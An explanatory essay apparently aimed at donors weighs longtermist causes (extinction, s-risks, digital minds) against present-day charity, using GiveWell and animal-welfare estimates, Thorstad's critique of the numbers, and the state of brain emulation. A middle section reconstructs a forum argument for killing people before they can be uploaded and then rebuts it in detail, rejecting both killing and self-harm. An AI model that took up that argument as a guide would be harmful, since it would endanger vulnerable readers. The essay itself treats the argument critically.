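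If F is negative, the model also implies that raising the chance of survival makes the future worse. With S at 80% and F at −10%, the future is worth −8% of the best feasible one, and making survival certain lowers that to −10%. Work on Flourishing would still help, because raising F improves the result even when F is negative. Unlike the argument from lost value, the argument for improving the future therefore doesn't depend on the future being good on balance.

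### Whether the future is good on balance

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first tried to answer this by imagining today's world spread across space. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominated, but negative when they used the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals dominated. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a person by the first method and a hundredth as much by the second. Other assumptions in the model were uncertain enough that changing them could reverse either result.

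Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on what powerful future beings will want. Some of it will probably be what we would value after careful reflection, and much of the rest will be things we are neutral about. These beings are much less likely to want exactly what we would hate. Some may create minds designed for great happiness, but few will create minds designed for misery. Indifferent owners could still hurt digital workers as a side effect, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect minds designed for work to suffer less per unit of computing power than minds designed to suffer. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most moral views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on strongly suffering-focused ones.

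DiGiovanni challenges this optimism on the grounds that bad things are simpler than good ones, an idea 80,000 Hours also mentions. Many longtermists think a really good future needs not only pleasure but also justice, beauty, knowledge and other things. If so, most futures might lack something essential, but extreme pain would be very bad in any of them. Suppose an ideal future is worth +100 and every other future −5. The average is positive only if the ideal future has more than about a 5% chance. If we count the suffering in the other futures ten times as heavily, making each worth −50, the ideal future needs more than about a 33% chance.

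Even people who wanted to spread happy life across the galaxy might cause a great deal of suffering along the way, as factory farming has. If no amount of happiness can make up for torture, a future with vastly more happiness than suffering could still be bad.

Pessimists also have to consider, as Tomasik did, that others might settle space if humans don't. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think aliens or a later species from Earth would probably do worse by our standards, because their values would be less like ours. They argue that this should make pessimists less opposed to human survival. How much less depends on how likely others are to settle space. If others had a 25% chance of settling the same region, their settlement would have to be over four times as bad as ours for human survival to reduce expected suffering. Newcomers might also arrive millions of years later and reach less of the universe,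 which would raise that threshold.

Much work to prevent extinction has other benefits. Work to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars also reduces the risk of disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the survivors with worse values and less careful governments. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing such disasters is about half as large as that of preventing extinction. Efforts against extinction often promote international cooperation too, though a donor who mainly wants cooperation might do better to fund it directly. Work to prevent an AI takeover does less to prevent disasters that people survive, because a takeover is more likely to end in extinction. But a hostile AI might settle space itself and create many digital minds without caring about their welfare, so even pessimists have a reason to prevent a takeover.

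The two sides disagree less about what to do than about whether the future will be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that survival work ranges from roughly neutral to extremely valuable, depending on the moral view, and they accept that donors with strongly suffering-focused views would probably do better to improve the future directly. Doubts about the future are not a reason to make extinction more likely, because extinction would kill billions of people who want to live. Critics of the survival case also reject trying to make it more likely.

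### Whether longtermists favour humans

If we prefer human settlers to alien ones because the humans' values would resemble ours, we may simply be favouring our own kind. JKM (2026) makes a broader version of this charge in an August forum post, *Longtermist EA’s Hidden Human Bias*, arguing that longtermists put too much emphasis on keeping humans alive, keeping them in power, and making AI systems serve human values. Effective altruists are supposed to be impartial, and an impartial observer would first ask whether humans would treat other minds well. JKM guesses that humanity has done more harm than good so far because of factory farming.

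The only person who replies in the comments says he is happy for longtermists to favour humans. He doesn't think the bias is very hidden, and suggests that one school of thought could openly serve human interests while another tries to be fully impartial. JKM finds that reply disappointing but thinks it plausible that an impartial person could also have good reasons to protect humanity. Some of the arguments above offer such reasons. For example, preventing a hostile AI from mistreating digital minds would benefit those minds, regardless of its effect on humans.

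JKM recommends putting digital minds near the top of the list and adopting MacAskill's approach to the future. 80,000 Hours keeps digital minds out of its core problems because it knows of fewer good opportunities in that area, but JKM argues that if the stakes are so high, finding those opportunities should be urgent. The same argument applies to s-risks, which 80,000 Hours ranks lower partly for the same reason. A search might turn up good projects for donors to fund, but it would not address the organisation's other reason, its guess that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction.

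## The case for relieving present suffering first

JKM wants effective altruists to search harder for ways to help digital minds. Ways to help people alive today are easier to find. GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, recommends four programmes in *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, along with a fund for donors who want "a high level of confidence in their impact".

People who would relieve present suffering first put great value on being confident that the suffering is real and that their help reduces it. They know that children are dying of malaria and that hens are living in cages, they know roughly what a dollar does about it, and they can check whether it worked. Many also believe that someone who is suffering now has a stronger moral claim on our help than someone who may never exist.

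### What a dollar does now

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly children under five in sub-Saharan Africa. GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs about $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $5,500 with mosquito nets, $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, and $4,500 with cash payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to have their babies vaccinated. At these prices, a donor with $30,000 could expect to save between five and nine lives, fewer than the ten implied by 80,000 Hours' figure of $3,000 per life.

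Figures for the number of lives saved by donations are estimates, because nobody counts those lives directly. GiveWell (2024) illustrated the method by explaining how $3,000 could save one life through a grant to Malaria Consortium, a charity that gives children medicine during the malaria season in Nigeria.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Deliver monthly courses of medicine at about $1.37 each | 2,189 courses |
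| Give each child an average of 4.4 courses over the season | 498 children treated |
| Estimate how many children would die of malaria in a year without the medicine | 4.1 deaths |
| Count only the 70% of deaths that fall in the malaria season | 2.9 deaths |
| Apply the 46% reduction in deaths estimated from academic studies | 1.3 lives saved |
| Allow for other funders moving their money elsewhere in response | 1.0 life saved |

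The third step includes older children who aren't treated, because treating the youngest reduces transmission to everyone else. The cost of saving a life depends heavily on the fifth step. It would be about $6,000 if the medicine prevented 23% of the deaths instead of 46%.

Costs also differ from place to place. Two grants to Malaria Consortium in March 2024 had estimated costs of about $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo. The headline figures are averages over grants made from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500, so they don't measure the effect of the next dollar. In a guide to its estimates, GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the first $1 million of nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves lives at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves lives at $8,000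 each. The average is about $6,700, but someone who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life saved. GiveWell describes its estimates as "often highly uncertain".

Estimates of the cost per life saved measure deaths prevented rather than suffering relieved. They leave out the suffering of children who survive malaria, which causes them a lot of it. A donor who cares mainly about suffering might therefore look at farm animals instead.

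*The Humane League*, a 2025 review by Animal Charity Evaluators, assessed a charity that presses companies to keep their promises to stop using eggs from caged hens. It estimated that this work helps about 11 hens per dollar. The hens still live on egg farms, but there is strong evidence that they suffer significantly less outside cages. The review also estimated that each dollar averts 88 "suffering-adjusted days" (range 17 to 351), each roughly a day of intense pain for one animal. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how much longer the companies would have taken without the pressure. Animal Charity Evaluators gave the calculation only moderate weight in its recommendation.

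The Humane League's own estimate is much lower, about two hens per dollar for its cage-free campaigns from 2015 to 2024. According to *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns*, a post by the charity on the EA Forum, other evaluators assume campaigns speed up a change that would have happened eventually, and multiply the number of hens by the years gained. The charity thinks hens would almost certainly stay in cages without campaigners, and it counts each hen once. It also includes the cost of winning the promises in the first place. It has not published the underlying data because it thinks outsiders would misinterpret them, so nobody else can check the figure.

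A $30,000 donation might therefore spare 60,000 hens from cages by one estimate, or help 330,000 by another. The estimates differ widely for a programme with a ten-year record, but both concern events that people can observe. Open Philanthropy reports that over 1,400 companies have carried out their cage-free pledges and that well over 300 million hens have avoided life in a battery cage.

### Finding out when a programme fails

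Estimates like these are more useful when people can discover errors in them. In 2022 GiveWell funded a charity called Evidence Action to run chlorine dispensers beside village water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turned a valve to add chlorine to their water, which killed germs. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant, its staff first estimated that the programme was about seven times as cost-effective as the benchmark they use to compare programmes.

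Early signs from Kenya suggested that fewer people were using Evidence Action's chlorine than the charity's monitoring showed. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* (2026) reports that an independent survey in Uganda and Malawi then found roughly 2 million users instead of 5 million. One reason was that the charity's own staff tested the water by matching its colour to a wheel, a subjective method that may have let them see the results they hoped for. GiveWell did not renew its support in those two countries, and its recent grants for safe water all include outside surveys. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* acknowledges that the monitoring had "systematic biases we failed to catch".

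Capable people overestimated the reach of a water programme by a factor of 2.5, even though anyone with a test kit could have checked the water. A programme against simulated hell has nothing comparable to test. If a donor funds it for 30 years and no simulated hell appears, the work may have succeeded, but it is also possible that nobody was going to build one or that somebody will later.

Suppose a successful programme would cut the chance of a simulated hell this century from 2% to 1%, and the donor starts out thinking success and failure equally likely. The chance of a century without a simulated hell is then 99% if the programme works and 98% if it doesn't. If the century ends without one, the donor's confidence that the programme worked should rise from 50% to about 50.3%, so the donor would learn almost nothing from waiting a hundred years.

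Supporters of s-risk work can look for earlier signs, such as whether a law passes or a company adopts a safeguard. Health charities rely on indirect signs too, as when the surveyors in Uganda measured chlorine rather than deaths. But researchers have studied how clean water affects child mortality, and nobody has studied how a law on digital minds affects suffering in later centuries. The evidence for cage-free campaigns falls somewhere in between. The Humane League contacted 129 companies in the United States in 2024, of which 55 talked with it and 22 began reporting progress. Animal Charity Evaluators warned that most companies with pledges due in 2025 were not reporting any progress. Campaigners can see which companies aren't reporting and put pressure on them, though they can't observe what those companies would have done if left alone.

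Feedback is a reason to trust a programme and helps improve it, but it doesn't make the programme more important. A donor who always preferred measurable results would have to turn down any attempt to prevent a rare disaster, including many that look sensible, such as preparing for a pandemic. Health programmes also have distant effects that nobody measures, so cluelessness is a problem for them too if the far future counts.

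### What we owe to those who exist

The moral argument, which doesn't depend on measurement, is that we owe help to people who exist, while creating happy people is at most a good thing to do. Our failure to help a child with malaria can harm that child, but if a possible person never comes into existence, nobody has missed out.

The phrase "those who exist" needs qualifying, though. No one can say which of the 498 children in GiveWell's example would have died without the medicine, so the donor isn't responding to a particular child's claim. Most of the hens that benefit from a cage-free pledge have not hatched when the company signs it, so a donor who gave no weight to beings who don't exist yet would have to ignore them. The malaria and cage-free programmes both aim to help children or hens that either exist already or almost certainly will.

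Longtermists also appeal to what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a government must choose between a safe and a leaky way to store toxic waste. The choice affects where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. If the government chooses the leaky store, then after a century or two, nearly everyone the leak poisons might owe their existence to that choice. If we had duties only to particular people whom our choices would make worse off, the government would have wronged hardly any of them. Most people think it would still have done something terrible, so they seem to accept that we have reasons to protect whoever turns out to exist.

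The argument from existence is also weaker against s-risk work than against work to ensure that humanity survives. If humanity dies out, the happy people of the far future never exist and can't complain, whereas the victims of an s-risk would exist, and their claims would be as real as a sick child's. Someone can consistently think that we have no duty to create happy lives but a strong duty not to let others create tormented ones.

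A more moderate version of the view would give extra weight to the living without ignoring everyone else. But counting each living person a thousand times would hardly change the comparison, because Newberry's 10^30 expected future lives are about 10^20 times the number of people alive today. A donor who wants to put present suffering first must either reject the idea that value adds up across lives or challenge the numbers.

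### Thorstad's challenge to the numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value of protecting humanity are far too high. The first mistake is to assume that a project can reduce risk over the whole future, when it can usually do so only for a limited period. The second is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything the project does not prevent. The third is to neglect population dynamics, for instance by assuming that our descendants will multiply until they fill all the space available.

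An invented example shows how much background risk can matter. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, starting with this one. Its chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, three centuries 0.512, and so on. These chances add up to an expected four centuries of survival. Now suppose a project removes all of the risk in this century but none of it later. The sum becomes 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which comes to five centuries, a gain of one.

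If we ignore the risk in later centuries and assume that people who survive this one will last another million years, or 10,000 centuries, then removing a 20% risk this century appears to gain 2,000 centuries. If the same risk recurs every century, the gain is only one century. This is also true when the risk is lower. At 0.1% per century, the expected future is 999 centuries without a project that removes this century's risk and 1,000 with it. With 11 billion people living in each century, a project that removed a thousandth of this century's risk would be worth about 11 million lives, which is a huge benefit but not an astronomical one.

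*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the EA Forum, rejects Thorstad's conclusion and starts from an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 people. Longtermists can also question the assumption that existential risk stays the same. Many believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high but will fall sharply once humanity learns to control its technology or spreads beyond Earth. In his blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad acknowledges that much depends on this hypothesis.

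A future drop in extinction risk doesn't have to be likely to make a difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that after this century the risk will fall to one in 100,000 per century. If it does, and humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 100,000 more centuries. Removing this century's 20% risk would then gain 20,000 centuries on average, and 1% of that is 200. The small chance of a safe future makes the project about 200 times as valuable as it was in the first calculation. Whether to accept that depends on how one arrives at the 1%, and on how far one trusts expected value when nearly all of it comes from an unlikely case.

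Thorstad wrote about efforts to keep humanity alive, but background risk also limits how bad an s-risk could be. If a regime that tortured uploaded minds had a 20% chance of collapsing in each century, it would last about five centuries on average. The suffering could still be immense, because computers could run many minds very fast. But anyone whose estimate assumes millions of years of suffering needs to explain how the regime could last that long.

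Doubts about the danger from AI could also shift priorities toward present suffering. Many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that if the main arguments for that danger are weak, work on problems such as poverty, global health and climate change may become relatively more attractive.

### Helping digital minds without the far future

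A donor can reject arguments based on astronomical numbers of future beings and still worry about digital minds. If some AI systems become conscious within the next few decades, many people alive today will see how we treat them. Helping those systems would be much like helping hens that haven't hatched yet, though an important difference is that nobody doubts the hens will exist. The donor would have to discount the benefit by the chance that such minds never exist or can't suffer, but would not need a view about the far future.

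This case has little to do with uploaded minds. In a 2024 debate on the EA Forum about whether AI welfare should be a priority, one participant who worked on the subject thought it very unlikely that anyone would emulate a whole brain before the critical attempts to make advanced AI safe. A donor persuaded by this case would probably fund research on whether AI systems can suffer, and support rules for the companies that build them, before funding any scheme to protect brain scans.

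Supporters in that debate argued that AI systems that are persons, or look like persons, could arrive within a decade. Working out how to treat them may take longer than that. It is better to prevent a problem than to fix it once companies depend on it, and factory farming shows how hard such a fix can be.

Critics answered that a problem's potential size doesn't show that it should be a priority. To compete with present causes, work on AI welfare would need at least a rough estimate of the suffering it prevents per dollar, to compare with work against factory farming. One critic was surprised that nobody had attempted one during the debate. Such an estimate would require guessing how many digital minds there will be, how much each will suffer, and how much of that suffering a grant could prevent.

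Supporters who appealed to the long term faced a version of the option-value argument that work on digital minds can wait until humanity has made AI safe and has very capable AI advisers to help. One reply was that the chance to reflect may never come, because within a few decades digital minds could become so involved in people's lives and the economy that later generations would find it extremely hard to change how these minds are treated.

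Supporters also thought it unreasonable to demand a detailed account in advance, since many effective altruists work on the risk of AI killing everyone even though nobody had given a very clear account of how that might happen. A critic replied that the lack of a clear account should count against that cause too. The critic favoured research on AI welfare, but wanted to know how much money it should get and why that money would do more good there than elsewhere.

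## The argument for deleting minds before they can be uploaded, and the replies

A thread on the discussion forum LessWrong proposed destroying minds before anyone could upload them, whereas most people who worry about digital minds want to protect them. The poster had been reading *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploaded minds, and feared that every upload would eventually end up in a simulated hell.

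The thread was posted in January 2018 at the latest, because its author also put the argument that month to Kaj Sotala, a researcher who had just published a paper on s-risks. The author described the argument as a trap, asked for help getting out of it, and wanted readers to show that acting on it would not be effective altruism.

### The argument in steps

1. An uploaded mind can last for an arbitrarily long time.
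2. Anyone with access to an upload's file can copy it, so a thief can steal a copy.
3. Some people are cruel, some of those people have power, and uploading will not change this.
4. Given enough time, a cruel person will almost certainly get hold of a copy of any particular upload.
5. Nothing guarantees that the copy will ever go free, and its captor can run many more copies at once, so there is no limit to how much suffering may follow.
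6. Someone who wants to minimise total suffering should therefore securely delete a person's mind before anyone can upload it.

"Delete" is misleading here. Deleting a stored scan destroys data, but before an upload exists, a person's mind exists only in their brain. For a living person, step 6 means killing them, and the argument doesn't justify that. Readers who find this subject distressing can call a crisis line or talk to someone they trust.

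The third step is hard to dispute. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the EA Forum, says it is easy to find people online who enjoy putting characters generated by language models through gory or distressing scenes. The post takes no position on whether this is wrong today, but predicts that it will be at some point as digital minds develop. It treats such cruelty as a reason to protect digital minds, whereas the thread treats it as a reason not to let them exist.

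### Capture and release

The fourth step relies on the fact that an event with the same small chance of happening every year will almost certainly happen given enough years. If an upload has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being captured each year, its chance of being captured is about 0.8% over 80 years and more than 99.99% over 100,000 years.

This counts a mind that is captive for one afternoon the same as a mind that is captive forever. How much of its life the upload spends in captivity also depends on how quickly the police find it or its captor dies or gives up. Suppose the chance of release is 1 in 10 each year. Captivity then lasts ten years on average, and the free periods between captures average 10,000 years. Over 100,000 years, the upload can expect about ten captures and 100 years of captivity, which is 0.1% of its life.

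In the long run, the share of time spent captive equals the chance of capture divided by the sum of the chances of capture and release. In this table, the chance of capture stays at 1 in 10,000 a year and only the chance of release changes.

| Chance of release each year | Average length of captivity | Share of time captive in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 years | 0.1% |
| 1 in 450 | 450 years | 4% |
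| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 91% |
| None | Forever | 100% |

Capture is almost certain in every row, so the thread's conclusion depends on how likely release is. In the fifth step, the author claims only that nothing guarantees release, which is true in every row. To show that uploads would spend most of their lives in torment, the author would have to show that release is extremely rare.

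It might be rare if the captor were a government, because a government would have no police to fear. The author imagined that American states with the death penalty might keep punishing a simulated copy of the prisoner after the execution. But governments also collapse, and the second row roughly matches the regime imagined earlier, which had a 20% chance of collapsing in each century.

The fourth step also assumes that the yearly chance of capture never falls towards zero. Suppose it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every century as security improves. The upload then has about a 1% chance of capture in the first century, 0.5% in the second, 0.25% in the third, and so on. These add up to about 2%, however long the upload lives. Capture becomes nearly certain over time only if the yearly chance stays high enough.

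When a commenter complained that the thread contained no estimates, the author offered some based on present-day America, including a 1% chance per year of being the victim of a violent crime. The author combined the frequency of ordinary crimes with a captivity that might never end, but most violent crimes are assaults or robberies that end quickly. If an upload had a 1% chance of capture each year, it would almost certainly be captured at some point in its first thousand years, and with a 1 in 10 chance of release each year, it would spend about 9% of its time in captivity. By contrast, someone who suffered one hour-long attack per century would spend about a millionth of their life in an attacker's hands.

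### What copying changes

So far the model includes only one copy of the upload, which is either free or captive. But a thief who copies a file leaves the original where it was, so the owner may never know, whereas a kidnapped person's family notices and calls the police. Captivity could therefore last much longer for a copy than for a kidnapped person, and freeing one copy would not free the others.

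The thief can also run many copies at once. For each year that the original spends free, the expected number of years its copies spend captive is roughly:

captive years = yearly chance of theft × average years until captivity ends × number of copies the thief runs

With a 1 in 10,000 chance of theft, ten years of captivity and one captive copy, there are 0.001 years of captivity for every year of freedom. With 1,000 captive copies the ratio is one to one, and with a million it is 1,000 to one. Copying can therefore make years of captivity outnumber years of freedom, even when each captive goes free fairly soon. Making more free copies doesn't improve the ratio if each of them is equally easy to steal.

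The hardware might not cost much. The thread's author supposed that an upload could run on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, and that an American household uses 900 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, enough to run about 60 minds continuously. Nobody knows whether computers will ever run a mind that efficiently. Hanson replied in the thread that torture isn't usually profitable, so it should make up only a small fraction of what uploads experience.

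Stolen copies might also spread from one captor to another. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* warns that extreme cruelty could become as easy as distributing child pornography online is now. Suppose each captive copy runs for ten years before someone finds it. If captors pass on a duplicate of each copy once every 20 years on average, each copy leads to half another on average, and one theft produces an average of two captive copies in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If they do so every five years, each copy leads to two more, and the number grows until captors run out of hardware or the authorities get better at finding copies.

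These possibilities are a good reason to make files hard to steal and stolen copies easy to find, but they also undermine the sixth step. One commenter expected a sadist to fill all the available hardware with victims and create new minds if there weren't enough uploads. Suppose a captor has room for 1,000 minds and a million stolen scans to choose from. If one of those people had never been uploaded, the captor would torture somebody else, or another copy of somebody else, and the total amount of suffering would be the same.

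A person's absence could reduce suffering if the captor wanted that particular victim, as a vengeful dictator might. But according to the thread, everyone who might be uploaded faced this danger, mostly from strangers. For most of them, being absent would change who suffered but not the amount of suffering.

The thread is upsetting partly because the victim would be a copy of you, with your memories. Sotala didn't think it mattered whose copy was tortured, because he doubts that personal identity is a fundamental fact about the world. Another commenter asked whether torturing two identical copies is worse than torturing one. If it isn't, running exact duplicates adds less suffering than the formula implies, though a captor could turn the copies into different minds by treating them differently.

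### Sotala's replies

Sotala agreed that the indefinite torture of uploads was a very frightening possibility. He thought some would plausibly happen in a world with uploads, because no one could detect it from outside without checking all the computations that people were running. But he thought the argument had several flaws.

He pointed out that if an endless life makes capture certain, it should make escape certain too. This answers the claim that a captive would probably never go free, as long as the chance of escape doesn't dwindle to nothing, but it doesn't show that captivity would be short. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of release each year, a mind is certain to escape eventually but still spends ten years captive for every year free.

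Sotala also observed that the argument isn't specific to uploading. Suppose medicine allowed people to live in their own bodies until the Sun went out. By the same reasoning, a sadist would eventually kidnap each of them, so it would be better to kill everyone before doctors could extend life that far. Hardly anyone finds this convincing. A yearly risk can be so low that the event remains unlikely even over a very long life.

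He acknowledged that uploads might be in more danger than people with bodies, because a thief could copy them without anyone noticing. The comparison therefore shows that a long life is not enough to support the argument. Its defenders have to rely on what is special about uploads, mainly how easy they are to copy and hide, and laws and technology might change these features.

Sotala's historical reply supports this. He noted that people ran a real risk of capture and enslavement in times of tribal warfare, and that large parts of the world have since almost eliminated that risk. People's safety depends on how their society protects them, and a society of uploads might develop its own protections. If it did, the yearly chance of capture would fall over time, as in the example where it halves every century.

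The end of slavery is an encouraging precedent but an incomplete one. The people who ended it could see the slaves, and many slaves could speak for themselves or run away, while a stolen copy of a mind in a private computer can do neither. Sotala suggested that an AI system might check everyone's computations, or that manufacturers might build computers that refuse to run torture simulations, but he admitted that both ideas seemed somewhat unlikely or even far-fetched.

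He then said that even if the argument were correct, it wouldn't justify killing people. We should treat killing someone who doesn't want to die, when this saves nobody else, as strictly forbidden unless there is an extraordinarily good reason to make an exception. The thread's author replied that people kill for much worse reasons than preventing endless suffering. That is true, but it doesn't make this reason good enough, particularly when it rests on guesses about a technology that doesn't exist.

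Sotala added that killing would be counterproductive. The killer would soon be in prison, and the public would associate everyone who worries about extreme suffering with murder. Others would distance themselves from the cause, leaving the movement less able to prevent such suffering. The danger is serious because the field is so small that one crime could determine what most outsiders knew about it.

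Sotala's view carries particular weight because he is sympathetic to the moral outlook behind the argument. He said he found it very compelling to refuse a whole city's happiness if it depends on one child's misery, as in Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". He still rejected killing and recommended trying to reduce s-risks in general. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. Sotala suggested supporting, among other things, research on aligning AI systems, since a superintelligent AI might either cause such suffering or help prevent it.

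### Consent and the good that the argument leaves out

Commenters objected most strongly to making this decision for other people. One wrote that nobody is in a position to decide which risks others should take. Another was already working towards a long future and was willing to accept some risk of suffering to have it. Killing that person for their own good would irreversibly override their judgement about their own life.

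The author compared preventing uploads to paying for anti-smoking advertisements aimed at people who don't want to quit, and asked why an altruist may try to change a stranger's risks in one case but not the other. But a smoker can ignore an advertisement. An altruist who worries about uploads could likewise publish warnings about companies with poor security, or campaign for a law against scanning people without permission, and leave everyone alive to make their own decisions.

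The author also compared the argument to the reasoning of people who burned heretics to save the rest of the community from hell. The author thought uploading was different because it offered "an actual, honest road to hell", with a risk above zero and possibly high. But nobody has measured that risk, and the people who burned heretics were sure about hell too. We should be suspicious of the premises when a method of reasoning can justify killing anyone, so long as the imagined punishment is bad enough.

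Several commenters pointed out that the author had counted only suffering. Computers that can run many tormented copies can also run many happy ones, and a longer life has room for more happiness as well as more suffering. In the first row of the table, 100,000 years of life contain about 100 years of captivity and 99,900 years of freedom. If life outside captivity is good, a year of captivity would have to be 999 times as bad as a year of freedom is good to make the whole life not worth living.

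The author answered that suffering needs only a small weight in the calculation, because an upload could suffer for an unlimited time. But the upload could also be happy for an unlimited time, so the same reasoning would give happiness an unlimited value. If both can grow without limit, we have to compare how fast they grow, which again depends on the share of time spent captive. One commenter added that no simulation can last forever, because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy.

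Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture won't be satisfied by these numbers, because even 100 years of captivity would be too many. But another commenter warned that giving suffering enough weight to justify killing potential uploads could also justify killing people in a refugee camp because their lives are likely to be hard. Almost everyone would see that as an atrocity, and the people in the camp have the same right to go on living as anyone else.

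Some commenters thought people should be free to make this choice about their own lives. Respect for consent rules out killing others, but neither it nor anything in the thread gives anyone a reason to end their own life. No uploaded human mind exists, and nobody knows whether one ever will. Anyone who doesn't want an uploaded copy can refuse to be scanned and support laws that make the refusal binding. Whether an upload, if one existed, should be able to have its own copies deleted is a separate question.

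The argument does not justify killing anyone or ending one's own life. Either act would destroy an existing life because of a danger that may never arise, and would not stop a cruel person from choosing another victim.

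## Whether digital minds that can suffer will exist, and how many

The argument for deleting minds depended on the assumption that uploads would exist and could suffer, and much of the case for preventing s-risks depends on a similar assumption about digital minds in general. A donor who doubts that assumption can agree that torture is terrible and still see little reason to spend money on preventing simulated hells.

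People may be unsure whether engineers can emulate a brain, whether the emulation would be conscious, or how many such minds there would be. Neuroscientists can answer the engineering question, but an emulation that works perfectly might still feel nothing. The number of minds depends largely on what they cost to run and who wants them. Only the questions about consciousness and numbers apply to digital minds that aren't copies of brains.

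### What a copy of a brain requires

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Only an emulation would be an uploaded mind. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

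Building an uploaded mind starts with a connectome, a map of every neuron in a brain and every synapse, or junction, between them. Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far this work has progressed.

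| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All of it, in several individuals |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | All of a female brain and a male central nervous system |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, only partly corrected |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, mostly uncorrected |

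The human sample came from an epilepsy operation and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only 104 that people had checked, which took over 3.5 hours per neuron. At that pace, checking a whole human brain would take 150 million people a year of full-time work.

Better software should greatly reduce the cost of mapping brains. The cost per neuron has already fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, which estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and cost at least $7 billion for proofreading alone. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way, but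 the essay argues that it could now be done in about five years for $100 million. It also predicts that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades.

A complete map of a brain's wiring, called a connectome, would not be enough to emulate the brain, because it records which neurons touch and how often, but not how strongly one affects another or how learning changes the connection. Researchers published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and models of the worm can now crawl realistically, but none reproduces everything it does. When experimenters stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some signals travel outside the synapses.

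Recordings from living brains could supply some of the missing information. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart, and a probe in a human brain picks up only about 100 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think current or near-future technology can't overcome the physical barriers to recording a whole human brain. Engineers would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry. Nobody knows how to do this yet, though researchers might learn how by studying small animals.

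Computing power is less of an obstacle. One team ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, at least 65 times slower than real time. The team based the connections on scans that averaged over blocks of tissue three millimetres across, so the network did not contain any person's memories. In 2025 another team simulated a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, as reported in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. That model drew on databases of cell types and connections, so it was not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

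A newer Stanford plan is to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Like the diary model, a twin trained this way might predict a brain's activity well without reproducing what causes it.

### The fly in the video

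In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head and fed. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" using only a map of the connections between neurons, the number of synapses in each connection, a record of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling the result "a real uploaded animal".

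Philip Shiu and colleagues published the brain model in a 2024 paper. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains what Shiu's team measured and what it assumed. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The wiring and synapse counts came from a real fly. Software predicted whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and the modellers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing because nobody could measure them one by one.

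When the team switched on the model's sugar-detecting neurons, activity spread through the network to a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which neurons would be active along the way. Experimenters tested such predictions in living flies and found that some were right and others were wrong.

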